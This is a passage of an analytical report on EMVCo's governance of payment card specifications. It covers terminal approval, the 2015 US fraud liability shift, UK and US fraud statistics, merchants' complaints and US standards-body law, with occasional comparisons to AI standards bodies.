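EMVCo sets no limit on the number of Advisors or on how many can come from one part of the industry. Terminal makers may profit from a specification that leads shops to replace their equipment, and each one on the Board of Advisors has the same vote as a retailer that would have to pay for the new equipment. If makers and processors greatly outnumber retailers, the Advisors could approve a specification by a wide margin even if every retailer voted no.

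Consumers are in a weaker position than merchants because they have no reserved seat, though cardholders also lose money to fraud. An Associate must belong to the payments industry or represent companies or groups that do, and it must have a commercial or technical interest in the specifications. Whether a consumer association would qualify is unclear. If it did, it would still have to convince the Board of Managers that it was committed to EMV deployment before it could vote. That might be difficult for a group whose main complaint was that the technology exposed cardholders to fraud. A consumer association could subscribe for $2,750 and comment on the 3-D Secure draft, but EMVCo could reject every comment.

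## How a voluntary specification becomes binding

EMVCo's specifications became nearly universal without EMVCo requiring anyone to use them. EMVCo writes the specifications and approves products, while the card networks make their own rules about using them. Banks and merchants comply largely because not complying costs them money. EMVCo has never penalized US merchants for keeping their old terminals, but since October 2015 the card networks have had rules that can make such a merchant pay the full value of a purchase made with a counterfeit card.

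### Getting a terminal approved

On 23 March 2023, EMVCo wrote to Windcave, a company in Auckland, to approve the part of a payment terminal that communicates with a chip card. Tokyo Testing Center had tested the part and written a report on it. The approval is due for renewal on 1 March 2027.

A manufacturer that wants an approval like this one registers with EMVCo, chooses a laboratory that EMVCo recognises, and declares which features its product supports. The laboratory tests the product with tools that EMVCo has vetted. Under EMVCo's *Contactless Product Approval Process*, the laboratory sends its report to the manufacturer, which decides whether to apply for approval. A manufacturer whose product fails can therefore fix it and try again before EMVCo sees any results. After the manufacturer applies and pays the fee, EMVCo reviews the report and issues a Letter of Approval if the product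 conforms.

EMVCo (2025) distinguishes three levels of testing:

| Level | What it checks | Who writes the test plan | Who decides whether the terminal passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the terminal and the card can exchange data, through the electrical contacts or by radio | EMVCo | EMVCo |
| 2 | Whether the terminal's payment software (the kernel) follows the specification | EMVCo, except for six older contactless kernels, whose plans the card networks manage | EMVCo |
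| 3 | Whether the installed terminal can complete a payment through the acquirer's and network's systems | Each payment network | Each payment network |

A terminal could pass Level 1 because it reads a card correctly, then fail Level 2 because it skips a step in the transaction. It could pass both and still fail in a shop because the acquirer's system cannot process its messages. Level 3 is meant to catch this kind of problem. EMVCo supplies a common framework for Level 3 and vets the test tools, but each network decides what a terminal must do to pass.

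An EMVCo letter may not be enough to put a terminal into use. Visa has told acquirers and merchants to make sure their contactless readers have approval from both EMVCo and Visa. In its guidance on building chip acceptance in the United States, Visa also asks to review terminal test results.

In one Level 2 approval letter, EMVCo said only that it had found "reasonable evidence" that the samples "sufficiently conform" to the chip specifications, and it kept the right to terminate the approval. Level 1 approvals expire after four years, and approvals of complete contactless products after three, unless the manufacturer renews them.

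EMVCo's approval of terminals covers performance and compatibility. EMVCo's *An Introduction to EMVCo Approvals and Evaluations* (2025) describes separate security evaluations, in which laboratories assess how well chips and mobile payment software resist attack. EMVCo is internationally accredited as a certification body for these evaluations. A shopkeeper can infer from EMVCo's approval that a terminal should work with customers' cards, but can infer much less about how well it would resist attack.

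### Who checks the laboratories

EMVCo does no testing itself. A laboratory that wants recognition applies to EMVCo and then picks an auditor from those EMVCo has qualified. According to EMVCo's *Laboratory Recognition Process*, the auditor reports on the laboratory's security, procedures and independence, and on whether it meets ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. EMVCo reads the audit and decides whether to recognise the laboratory.

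By the end of 2025, EMVCo had qualified 181 test tools for use by its 78 recognised laboratories. It published 1,406 of its 11,627 approved or evaluated products that year.

The manufacturer pays the laboratory, which creates a conflict of interest. A laboratory known for rejecting products could lose customers to a more lenient one. EMVCo limits this problem by requiring vetted tools and reviewing the reports, and a laboratory that EMVCo stopped recognising would lose this work altogether. Payment failures in shops would also soon expose lenient compatibility testing.

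EMVCo's owners have little reason to approve another company's faulty terminal, because they lose a transaction every time a payment fails. This makes EMVCo a more credible judge of terminals than it would be of its owners' products. A standards body owned by AI developers would be approving its owners' models.

### Who pays for a $500 counterfeit purchase

Suppose a thief copies the magnetic stripe of a customer's chip card onto a blank card and uses the copy to buy a $500 television in a US shop. The customer notices the purchase, and the bank refunds the money. Either the bank or the shop must absorb the $500.

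Before October 2015, the bank generally did. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, explain that issuers were liable for most fraud in shops, whatever terminal the shop used. On 1 October 2015, the networks changed their rules so that the loss falls on the merchant if the bank has issued a chip card and the merchant has no chip terminal. This is the liability shift. Visa's *EMV Liability Shift* gives the result for each combination of card and terminal:

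| Customer's genuine card | Shop's terminal | Who loses $500 before October 2015 | Who loses $500 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer | Issuer |
| Stripe only | Chip | Issuer | Issuer |
| Chip | Stripe only | Issuer | Merchant |
| Chip | Chip | Issuer | Issuer |

In the third case, the bank reverses the payment through a chargeback. The company that processes the shop's card payments takes $500 out of the shop's account and returns it to the bank. The shop can dispute this, but if it fails, it loses both the $500 and the television.

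If the shop had owned a chip terminal, the bank would generally have borne the loss. But the shop still has to use the terminal properly. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Navigating the EMV Liability Shift*, liability can also depend on whether the terminal read the chip and, if not, whether the payment request indicated this to the issuer.

The rule covers a narrow set of frauds. It does not apply to online purchases, for which merchants were generally liable already. Visa also did not extend the liability shift to lost and stolen cards, so if the thief had stolen the customer's real card, the shop would not have become liable under the shift for using an old terminal. Mastercard, American Express and Discover did extend it to those cards, and they treat a chip card used with a PIN as more secure than one used without.

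The U.S. Payments Forum's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?* tells companies that the shift "is not a mandate" because nobody will penalise them for missing the date. The distinction matters to a restaurant that rarely sees counterfeit cards, which can keep its old terminal at little cost, whereas a fine would affect it as much as any other shop. But for a shop that criminals do target, a series of $500 losses has much the same effect as a penalty.

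### Why the liability shift worked

Before the shift, a bank gained little by issuing chip cards while few shops could read them. Afterward, it gained most when shops were unprepared, because each chip card it issued could move counterfeit losses onto any shop without a chip terminal. As more banks issued chip cards, those shops became liable for more of the fraud at their tills. They could move that liability back to the banks by installing chip terminals.

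Hayashi and her co-authors measured how much the rule cost merchants. They compared Visa and Mastercard payments authorised by signature in the year after the shift with those in a year before it. Merchants' fraud losses in shops rose from $1.02 to $6.88 per $10,000 of sales. In the later year, merchants lost $9.24 per $10,000 on stripe payments and 2 cents on chip payments. They attribute most of the increase on stripe payments to the new rule, because total fraud on those payments had not risen.

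The losses varied greatly by type of business, and so did the speed of the move to chips:

| Type of merchant | Merchants' fraud loss per $10,000 of stripe sales | Chip's share of in-person sales |
|---|---|---|
| Department, big-box and clothing stores | $25.43 | 32% |
| Grocery, food and drug stores | $12.56 | 46% |
| Travel | $8.96 | 18% |
| Petrol stations | $5.29 | 1% |
| Restaurants | $2.99 | 13% |

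Department stores and grocers stood to lose the most to fraud, and they adopted the chip fastest. On $1 million of magnetic-stripe sales, a department store would have lost about $2,500 and a restaurant about $300. Adoption did not match losses exactly, since grocers had adopted the chip more widely than department stores despite losing half as much.

Petrol stations are close to a control group, because the networks had postponed the liability shift for fuel pumps. Only 1% of their in-person sales used the chip. Much of the gap with other merchants probably reflects the cost and difficulty of replacing fuel pumps, which is also why the networks gave petrol stations more time. Still, the figure suggests that merchants would have upgraded more slowly without the threat of losses.

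### How fast banks and merchants moved

The first network announced its plans for US chip cards in 2011, and others followed in 2012. Visa's timetable, as Visa (2014) set it out, had acquirers ready to process chip payments in 2013, two years before merchants faced the liability shift. Most merchants nevertheless missed the date. Visa (2019) counted 392,000 US merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015, about a tenth of the number that did so less than four years later. The intermediate figures come from Visa's review of 2015 and from Visa (2018):

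| Date | US locations accepting chip cards | Visa chip cards in the US |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 392,000 | 159 million |
| December 2015 | 766,000 | 212 million |
| March 2018 | 2.9 million (63% of storefronts) | 484 million (67% of Visa cards) |
| June 2019 | 3.7 million (80% of storefronts) | 521 million (72% of Visa cards) |

The number of locations accepting chip cards almost doubled in the three months after the liability shift took effect. By March 2017, it had passed 2 million, or 44% of storefronts, and more than three-quarters of those locations belonged to small and medium-sized businesses (Visa, 2017). Banks started earlier, increasing the number of Visa chip cards more than sevenfold during 2015.

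A chip payment needs both a chip card and a chip terminal, so issuing cards and installing terminals did not guarantee that people used the chip. Federal Reserve figures imply that Americans used the chip for 2% of in-person card payments in 2015, 19% in 2016, 42% in 2017 and 57% in 2018. By 2022, seven years after the liability shift, the share was 87.5%, according to the Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Detailed Data* (2024).

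Some merchants were late through no fault of their own. A shop could not process chip payments until its new terminal was certified, and the wait for certification was long. A small shop that bought a chip terminal in the summer of 2015 but was still waiting in November would have lost the whole $500 on the counterfeit purchase. Hayashi and her co-authors suggest that processors may have certified large merchants first.

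Visa responded by softening its rule. From July 2016, banks could no longer charge counterfeit purchases of less than $25 back to merchants. From that October, the bank also had to absorb any further losses once an account had ten counterfeit transactions. Both limits were due to last until April 2018. They would have helped the shop that sold the $500 television only if the thief had already used the same account at least ten times. The networks gave fuel retailers far more relief, moving the deadline for pumps from October 2017 to October 2020, then to April 2021 because of the pandemic, as Digital Transactions' *The U.S. EMV Chip Card Count Surpasses 1 Billion* (2020) reported.

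Other countries finished moving to chip cards long before the United States did. The United Kingdom began in 2002 and had nearly finished by 2006. Hayashi and her co-authors note that the United States lagged partly because no government initiative or mandate required the change. The size of the US market probably also slowed the change, so the comparison cannot show how much time a mandate would have saved.

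Worldwide, chip cards made up 72% of all cards issued at the end of 2024. Over the following year, the number in circulation rose from 14.7 billion to more than 15.6 billion, and the chip's share of in-person transactions rose from 96% to more than 97%, according to EMVCo's newsletter for the second quarter of 2026. EMVCo's six owners supply the data for these figures.

### What the split between EMVCo and the networks achieves

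EMVCo says it has "no involvement in setting liability shift dates", which keeps its work narrow. Engineers from Visa and UnionPay can agree on how a terminal should read a chip without agreeing on whether a shop or a bank should pay for fraud. A country's domestic network can also adopt the specifications and write its own rules about who must use them.

The split probably also lowers the owners' risk under competition law, which generally gives rivals more freedom to cooperate on a technical design than to agree on commercial terms. If the six networks had used EMVCo's Board to move counterfeit losses onto merchants, they would have jointly changed the terms on which nearly every US shop accepts cards. Each network can instead say that it changed its own rules independently.

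The networks' decisions were similar, however. U.S. Payments Forum (2017) lists 12 networks that applied the counterfeit shift from October 2015, including every owner of EMVCo except JCB. The U.S. Payments Forum's *Understanding Fraud Liability for EMV Contact and Contactless Transactions in the U.S.* (2019) describes these policies as independently developed. That is possible, because the first network announced its plans publicly and the others could follow. Merchants also use the same terminal for several networks, so a common date was convenient for everyone. The networks differed on some details, such as stolen cards and the date for cash machines, which is some evidence that they did not settle everything together.

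Even if each network acted alone, the formal separation between EMVCo and the networks is misleading about EMVCo's influence. The law firm Orrick (2015) wrote that the four big US networks had pushed for chip cards both individually and through their "jointly-controlled" EMVCo. A Visa employee can help write a requirement at EMVCo, where it is voluntary, and Visa can then make merchants that have not adopted the technology liable for fraud. It would still be true for EMVCo to say that it requires nothing and for Visa to say that it relies on a specification developed with the whole industry.

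A retailer can comment and vote at EMVCo only on the specifications. If it thinks that October 2015 is too early, or that banks should bear more of the fraud losses, it has to persuade each network separately, and it cannot credibly threaten to stop taking Visa. In 2012, the US industry set up a forum where merchants, banks and networks could coordinate the move to chips, but the first network had already announced its plans.

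## What card-scheme control did for security and for merchants

Counterfeit fraud on UK-issued cards fell by 96% between 2004, when the country was moving to chip cards with PINs, and 2025. Total card fraud still rose, from about £504 million a year to £595 million, because criminals turned to online purchases, where the chip offers no protection. In the United States, merchants accuse the card networks of using EMVCo to keep security weak and competitors out. EMVCo denies this, and both sides have a lot of money at stake.

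### Card fraud in the UK

UK banking trade bodies publish losses by type of fraud. Remote purchases are those that customers make online, by phone or by post:

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2012 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £129.7m | £42.1m | £16.3m | £4.7m |
| Lost and stolen cards | £114.4m | £55.2m | £95.1m | £109.8m |
| Remote purchases | £150.8m | £245.8m | £506.4m | £423.5m |
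| All card fraud | £504m | £388m | £671.4m | £594.9m |
| Remote purchases as a share of the total | 30% | 63% | 75% | 71% |

The 2004 figures come from The Register's *UK card fraud hits £505m* (2005) and Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost £504 million in UK*. The 2012 figures come from *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at the University of Cambridge. The rest come from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The 2012 total is the sum of the separate categories, and none of the figures are adjusted for inflation.

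Chip and PIN became mandatory in the UK in 2005, but cards still carried a magnetic stripe. Criminals copied the stripes and used the copies in countries without chip terminals. Fraud abroad rose by 77% in 2007, to £207.6 million, or 39% of all UK card fraud, according to Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%*. Counterfeit losses peaked at £169.8 million in 2008, then began to fall steadily. The industry attributed the fall to the spread of chip terminals outside the UK.

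This is good evidence for EMVCo's founding argument that chip cards could not fully protect their holders until other countries adopted a compatible design.

The PIN matters more than the chip when a thief has the genuine card. Losses on lost and stolen cards halved between 2004 and 2012, then doubled by 2025. The early part of this rise surprised Douglas King of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, because the PIN is supposed to prevent such fraud (King 2019, *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*). Contactless payments may explain some of the rise, since small ones usually need no PIN. UK Finance also points out that people now have more cards to lose.

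Fraud on remote purchases has become the main problem. UK Finance counted 3.2 million cases in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2016. The average loss per case has fallen from £300 to £132 over the past decade, partly because banks now ask customers to confirm many purchases with a one-time passcode. Criminals respond by tricking customers into handing over the code.

Card fraud has nevertheless fallen as a share of spending. It took about £14 of every £10,000 spent in 2004, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*, and £5.70 in 2025. The chip explains only part of the fall, because banks also have better software for spotting suspicious payments. UK Finance says the industry stopped another £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025.

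### Why shops came before websites

Remote purchases were already the largest category of UK card fraud in 2004. The Light Blue Touchpaper post argues that they received relatively little security investment, perhaps because the losses fell on many merchants. Losses in shops were more likely to fall on banks, which are fewer and more influential. Chip and PIN, which protects payments in shops, cost £1 billion to £2 billion.

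If this explanation is right, security spending went toward reducing the losses of the most influential parties. An industry-owned standards body would be prone to the same bias even if everyone in it were competent and honest, because its members would naturally start with the losses they could see in their own accounts.

Better protection for online purchases was possible. In France, fraud on remote purchases fell sharply in 2016 and 2017. King attributes the fall to stronger checks on customers' identities, which banks offered to 98% of cardholders, and to 3-D Secure, which 73% of merchants by then supported.

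UK losses on remote purchases also fell after 2008, from £328.4 million to £245.8 million in 2012, and the industry credited 3-D Secure. But some banks had changed their terms at the same time. Royal Bank of Scotland required customers to accept that they were "financially responsible for all uses" of its version. The official figures count losses to banks and merchants, but not to customers whose bank refuses a refund. Some of the apparent fall may therefore reflect losses that were shifted to customers.

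Nobody knows how large these missing losses are. UK financial firms received 483,666 complaints about disputed charges in the first half of 2012, but many of those would have had nothing to do with card fraud. In the United States, where the Federal Reserve does collect this data, cardholders bore more than a fifth of debit card fraud losses in 2023.

### The first year of chips in the United States

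The same shift to remote purchases began in the United States almost at once. The liability shift for counterfeit cards took effect in October 2015, and the Federal Reserve (2018) collected fraud figures from the card networks for that year and the next. The losses per $10,000 come from King's analysis of the same data:

| Measure | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's share of in-person spending | 3.2% | 26.4% |
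| Counterfeit card fraud | $3.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
| All in-person fraud | $3.7 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Remote fraud | $3.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent | $12.20 | $9.30 |
| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent | $15.50 | $18.70 |

In-person fraud fell by $0.8 billion and remote fraud rose by $1.2 billion. Total fraud per $10,000 barely changed, from $13.55 in 2015 to $13.45 in 2016. Growth in online shopping explains only part of the rise in remote fraud, because remote fraud also rose relative to remote spending.

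One year is too short to judge the chip, especially when chip payments made up only a quarter of in-person spending by the end of that year. But the later figures for debit cards are discouraging. By 2023, when most in-person payments used the chip, debit card fraud losses per dollar spent were more than double their 2011 level.

### Four countries with the same specifications

These figures can show that the chip works against counterfeiting, but not that the card networks had to control the standard, because none of them includes a comparison with a chip standard written by a more open body.

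French banks first tested chip cards in the 1980s, before EMV existed, and all of them issued the cards by 1994. King attributes France's very low counterfeit fraud to this early start. A national design could evidently protect people at home, so EMVCo mainly added protection across borders. A body that included merchants and banks might also have achieved this, but it might have taken longer to agree.

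Countries that share EMVCo's specifications have also had very different results. In 2017, fraud losses were €5.40 per €10,000 spent on French cards and £7.00 per £10,000 on British ones. Australia lost A$7.50 per A$10,000, almost double its 2010 rate, even though it was moving to chips during those years. Criminals there kept using counterfeit cards at cash machines, which did not have to accept chips until the end of 2016, and remote purchases made up 85% of all losses. The US rate was much higher, at $13.45 per $10,000 in 2016.

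The specifications alone cannot explain these gaps, which also depended on when each country adopted the chip, whether banks required a PIN, and how thoroughly they checked online purchases. EMVCo controls none of these decisions, but its owners strongly influence all of them through their own network rules.

### Flaws that outsiders found

In 2010, researchers at the University of Cambridge showed that a thief could use a stolen chip card without knowing its PIN. They put a device between the card and the terminal. The device signalled to the terminal that the PIN was correct, while the card processed the purchase as one that needed no PIN. From 2020, researchers at ETH Zurich built mathematical models of the EMV protocols and found ways to make large contactless purchases without the PIN.

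The researchers could do this because EMVCo publishes its final specifications for free. They did not need to become Associates or ask a card network for permission, and other researchers could check their results. Fraudsters could read the same documents, but it would have been difficult to keep them secret when thousands of companies build products from them.

Mastercard added checks to its network after ETH Zurich reported a flaw that affected its cards. British banks, however, continued to refuse refunds to people harmed by a published flaw, on the grounds that the banks' records showed a correct PIN. The Light Blue Touchpaper post objected that researchers had already shown those records to be unreliable.

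EMVCo has a security group that monitors attacks, and it says it works closely with researchers and academics (EMVCo (2025)). In 2025 it began to retire some older chip features, including one that lets an unattended terminal check a PIN without encrypting it. It also improved its relay-fraud defence, which checks for the small delays that relaying causes (EMVCo).

An AI standards body could get some of the same benefit by publishing its tests in full. Outside researchers could then point out any that were too easy. Anyone can buy a payment terminal, but researchers would still need access to the models to check whether a developer had reported its results correctly.

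### Is 2040 soon enough?

At the start of 2026, EMVCo said it did not expect quantum computers to pose a practical threat to its technology "before 2040 – maybe never". A large enough quantum computer could break some of the encryption in use today, but nobody has built one yet.

Michael Ward, who chairs EMVCo's security working group, explains the reasoning in EMVCo's *Quantum Computing and EMV Chip*. For most payments, the card uses quantum-resistant methods to produce a code that the issuer checks online. But some terminals, such as railway ticket barriers, have to check the card without contacting the issuer. They rely on public-key cryptography, which a quantum computer could break. A criminal could then make a fake card that opened the barrier but failed in most shops.

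Ward also argues that cards are less exposed than other systems to criminals who collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later, because a code that authenticated a train journey in 2026 will be worthless in 2040, while a stolen diplomatic message may still be valuable.

Others in the industry have sounded more worried. FS-ISAC's *The Impact of Quantum Computing on the Payment Card Industry* (2025), from a body through which financial firms share threat information, warns that experts expect quantum computers to break all widely used public-key methods. Mastercard, one of EMVCo's owners, has promoted cards built to EMVCo's newer contactless specifications as protection against quantum attacks (Finextra's *Mastercard to issue quantum resistant contactless cards*), though it also had a commercial interest in doing so. The two positions are compatible, since it is reasonable to prepare for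 a threat that is more than a decade away.

Official warnings became more urgent on 2 December 2026, when three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. US agencies already had a 2035 deadline to finish that move, and deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

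British regulators asked banks for contingency plans in case encryption proved weaker than expected, but left the existing deadlines for new encryption unchanged (Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026)). The Bank of England also pressed lenders to move faster, according to Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026). Independent experts saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly (Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

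EMVCo does not appear to have revised its estimate since these warnings. The warnings do not prove the estimate wrong, because it concerns quantum computers and the agencies described the AI discoveries as an additional concern. But even a correct estimate could give a false sense of security, because an AI system might find a weakness in a card's cryptography that attackers could exploit without a quantum computer.

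A replacement for the vulnerable methods would also have to start by about 2029 to be in place by 2040, if it went at the pace of the US move to chip cards. That move was still not quite complete 11 years after the first network announced its plans. EMVCo has been studying the problem since 2016 and held a meeting on it in March 2026. Ward says EMVCo already has several proposals for protecting offline payments. If it waits too long, transport operators, shops and banks will bear most of the losses, and none of them has a seat on the board that decides when to act.

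### The merchants' case against EMVCo

In December 2019, a coalition called the Secure Payments Partnership published "Payment Insecurity", a white paper on EMVCo by the payments consultant René Pelegero. Pelegero concluded that the card companies' ownership of EMVCo had "put profits ahead of security" and left the United States with a fraud-prone system. NACS, which represents convenience stores and helped found the coalition, summarises the paper in *Report Outlines How Credit Card Networks Undermine Security, Block Competition* (2019).

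The white paper called EMVCo "a vehicle for collusion among the card companies". EMVCo told American Banker that the paper contained factual errors and lacked supporting data, but declined to say what the errors were. It also complained that the coalition had published without giving it a chance to comment. According to Walker (2019), a vice president of the food retailers' association FMI, the coalition had already met EMVCo and all the global card brands.

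Both sides have a financial interest. The coalition's founders included the National Retail Federation, whose members pay card fees, and the debit networks STAR and SHAZAM, which compete with Visa and Mastercard for payments. EMVCo's owners earn money when payments run over their networks. Merchants who want lower fees can still be right about security.

Pelegero was right that the United States had unusually high fraud, but his claim that fraud had fallen in the rest of the world was too simple. Australia's fraud rate had nearly doubled, and total losses on UK cards were 55% higher in 2017 than in 2010. Both countries also used EMVCo's specifications, so a better explanation for the high US rate has to include what American banks and networks did with those specifications.

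### Chips without PINs

Merchants' clearest complaint about security is that most US credit cards came with a chip but no PIN. The National Retail Federation (NRF) says retailers repeatedly asked the card networks to enable PINs and the industry refused. The NRF believes PINs would stop fraud with lost and stolen credit cards.

UK experience supports a weaker version of this claim. Losses on lost and stolen cards fell by half after the country adopted the PIN, but later returned to nearly their old level. PINs would also not have prevented fraud in online purchases, where most of the losses now occur.

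EMVCo generally replies that its specifications are flexible enough for different countries and that it does not require anyone to use them (EMVCo). That is a good reply here. British banks used the specifications with a PIN, so EMVCo did not prevent American banks from doing the same. The networks and the banks are responsible for the lack of PINs in America, and they may have feared that customers who forgot a PIN would use another card.

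But the reply also shows that a specification guarantees little when it lets others decide how strong a security check should be. EMVCo could offer a strong option and a weak one, and its owners could then accept the weak one on their networks. An AI standard could have the same defect if it described a thorough safety test but let each developer decide whether to run it.

### Tokens and the choice of network

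Tokenisation replaces a card number with a substitute, called a token, that a thief cannot use elsewhere. For example, a customer who pays with a phone may never reveal the real number to the shop. Somebody has to convert the token back into the card number before the bank can approve the payment, and for many cards Visa or Mastercard does this.

This creates a problem for competition. US rules require every debit card to work on at least two unrelated networks, so that the merchant can choose the cheaper one. Suppose a shop wants to send a $60 payment over STAR, but only Mastercard can convert the token. If Mastercard refuses to convert it for payments on a rival's network, the shop cannot in practice use its legal right to choose.

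EMVCo replies that its specifications support competition between networks and let merchants choose which one to use. Even if they do, EMVCo's owners could still use the specifications in ways that limit competition. In December 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission announced an order requiring Mastercard, one of EMVCo's owners, to give rival networks the account details they need to process tokenised debit payments. The commission alleged that Mastercard had withheld those details when customers paid online with digital wallets. Mastercard agreed to the order, so no court ruled on the allegation.

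The order is the strongest outside support for the merchants' case, but it concerned Mastercard's conduct and made no finding against EMVCo. No regulator or court appears to have found that EMVCo broke competition law, so the white paper's charge of collusion remains unproven.

EMVCo is improving a feature that links a token to the underlying card account. It says it is making the changes in response to industry feedback and that they will help with cards that carry more than one network's brand. The changes may make such cards easier to handle online, but they do not require Visa or Mastercard to convert a token for a competitor.

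### Online checkout

EMVCo's Secure Remote Commerce lets customers pay online without typing their card number at every shop. Doug Kantor, a lawyer for the Secure Payments Partnership, feared that Visa and Mastercard would use their own rules to make merchants adopt it, which would give other companies less reason to develop something better. He told American Banker, "We may lose a generation of innovation in payments."

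EMVCo answered that open and flexible specifications make payments work together securely around the world. It had also invited public comment on an early draft in 2018. Thad Peterson, the analyst who defended the networks' ownership of EMVCo, suggested that the coalition join EMVCo's work with the World Wide Web Consortium and the FIDO Alliance. He said this work would let merchants accept any kind of payment.

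Kantor's prediction is hard to test because nobody can count the products that companies decided not to build. EMVCo has since extended the specification to electric vehicle charging, and in 2026 it was looking for ways to simplify it. That suggests the specification had become complicated to use, but it does not show that merchants would have had a better alternative without it.

### The sister body for data security

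Merchants make a similar complaint about the PCI Security Standards Council, whose rules apply to any shop that stores or handles card numbers. The National Retail Federation objected in 2016 to the card companies' control of the council. It later described the rules as "proprietary regulations" from a "card-dominated" body and called for open standards that others could help set.

The retailers' frustration is understandable, because merchants were paying to meet requirements that they had not agreed to and that did not guarantee security. A panellist at a 2015 Kansas City Fed conference recalled that Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for merchants, complied with PCI's standard when criminals broke into its systems in 2008. One breach does not show that the standard was useless, since weaker companies might have suffered more without it. A more open body could also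 have failed to foresee the attack.

### Did the reforms answer the complaint?

Kantor objected mainly to how EMVCo made decisions. In 2019, merchants and community banks could advise EMVCo, but only its six owners made final decisions. He saw a "night-and-day difference" between giving advice and belonging to the body that decides.

EMVCo's reforms of 2020 and 2021 dealt with part of this. Merchants gained easier access to the Board of Advisors, and the Advisors gained a vote on the release of major specifications. EMVCo announced the first of these changes before the white paper appeared, so the paper cannot have caused it, although years of pressure from merchants may have. EMVCo now says that everyone with an active interest in its technology can vote by joining the Board of Advisors. It does not mention in the same passage that its owners decide who may join and can override the vote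 if they are unanimous.

The reforms did not change EMVCo's ownership or the seats on its governing board, and the merchants were not satisfied. In February 2023, while campaigning for its bill on card fees, the Merchants Payments Coalition still described EMVCo as under the control of Visa and Mastercard.

Even full voting rights at EMVCo would not have settled the merchants' complaints about PINs and tokens, because the card networks and banks decide those issues outside EMVCo.

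## Legal tests of a fair standards process

No general US law requires a private standards body to give outsiders a say, but federal policy favours bodies that do, and Congress has given them some protection from antitrust lawsuits. EMVCo does not fully meet any of the criteria for these benefits. This is lawful, but competitors who write rules together without meeting the criteria take a greater legal risk.

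### Five attributes of an open standards body

Federal agencies need technical standards when they regulate products or buy them. Since 1980, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, has encouraged them to use private standards instead of writing their own. Its policy is called Circular A-119, and Congress put the core of it into law in the mid-1990s. Agencies must generally use "voluntary consensus standards", which come from bodies with five attributes. OMB (2016) defines them in the current version of the circular:

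| Attribute | What the standards body must provide |
|---|---|
| Openness | Meaningful opportunities for interested parties to take part, without discrimination, in a transparent process |
| Balance | Involvement from a broad range of parties, with no single interest dominating decisions |
| Due process | Published rules, adequate notice, enough time to review drafts, access to other participants' objections, and an impartial way to resolve conflicts |
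| Appeals | Impartial handling of complaints about procedure |
| Consensus | General agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections |

An agency can still use a standard from a body that lacks some of these attributes, for example when no suitable voluntary consensus standard exists. But OMB tells agencies to consider how far the body met the five criteria, and whether its fees kept out small firms, public interest groups or the general public. EMVCo's fees for early drafts would count against it.

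Federal agencies rely heavily on traditional standards bodies. *Antitrust and Balance of Interests in Standards Development* (Baron and Larouche, 2019) examined 22,800 standards that federal regulations had incorporated by 2016. It set aside those from governments, single companies, and foreign or international bodies, and some whose listed source was a publisher. Organisations accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) had issued at least 11,276 of the remaining 14,365, or 78%. None of the standards came from an organisation with "consortium" in its name, but this is a crude test because it would also miss EMVCo.

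A consortium may also find it harder to get government experts into its meetings. Baron and Larouche say federal policy expects agencies to take part only in bodies that meet the procedural requirements.

### The one-third criterion

OMB does not say how many votes an interest group can have before it dominates, but ANSI, which accredits US standards developers, gives a number. According to ANSI (2025), balance has historically meant that "no single interest category constitutes more than one-third of the membership" of the body that votes on a safety-related standard. For other standards, no category should have a majority. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that these rules remain in effect unchanged.

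An interest category is a group with a similar stake in the result. ANSI tells developers to consider at least producers, users and people with a general interest. If 12 people vote on a safety standard for lawn mowers, no more than four should represent lawn mower makers. The makers then cannot approve a weak standard without votes from several people outside their industry.

ANSI's guidance treats balance as a goal and requires only outreach. If five of the 12 members represented makers, the body would have to look for more users, unless ANSI had approved a different formula for balance. It could keep its accreditation if it searched in good faith and found nobody.

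Some of ANSI's other rules are firmer. Standards developers may not impose "undue financial barriers" or make voting conditional on membership in an organisation. They must tell voters about unresolved objections, and voters can then change their votes.

### Why competitors need protection

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A standard written by competitors can do this by shutting out a rival's product or forcing worse terms on suppliers or customers.

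Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", so the plaintiff does not have to prove that the particular agreement harmed competition. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", studying the market and the agreement's actual effects. A company that wins an antitrust lawsuit can normally collect three times its losses.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 reduces the antitrust risk for some standards bodies. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their standards work, and a body that has notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission does not have to pay triple damages. To qualify, a body needs procedures that incorporate the five attributes in Circular A-119.

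The Act protects the standards body, but according to a congressional report quoted by Baron and Larouche, it does not change the antitrust treatment of the companies that take part.

### A letter about boilers

In the early 1970s, McDonnell & Miller dominated the US market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. A smaller company, Hydrolevel, began to win customers with a device that included a time delay.

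A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of a subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose boiler code most US states had adopted into law. He and his colleagues worked with the subcommittee's chairman on a letter asking whether a device with a time delay would satisfy the code. The chairman drafted the reply, which cast doubt on such devices, and ASME sent it on its own stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

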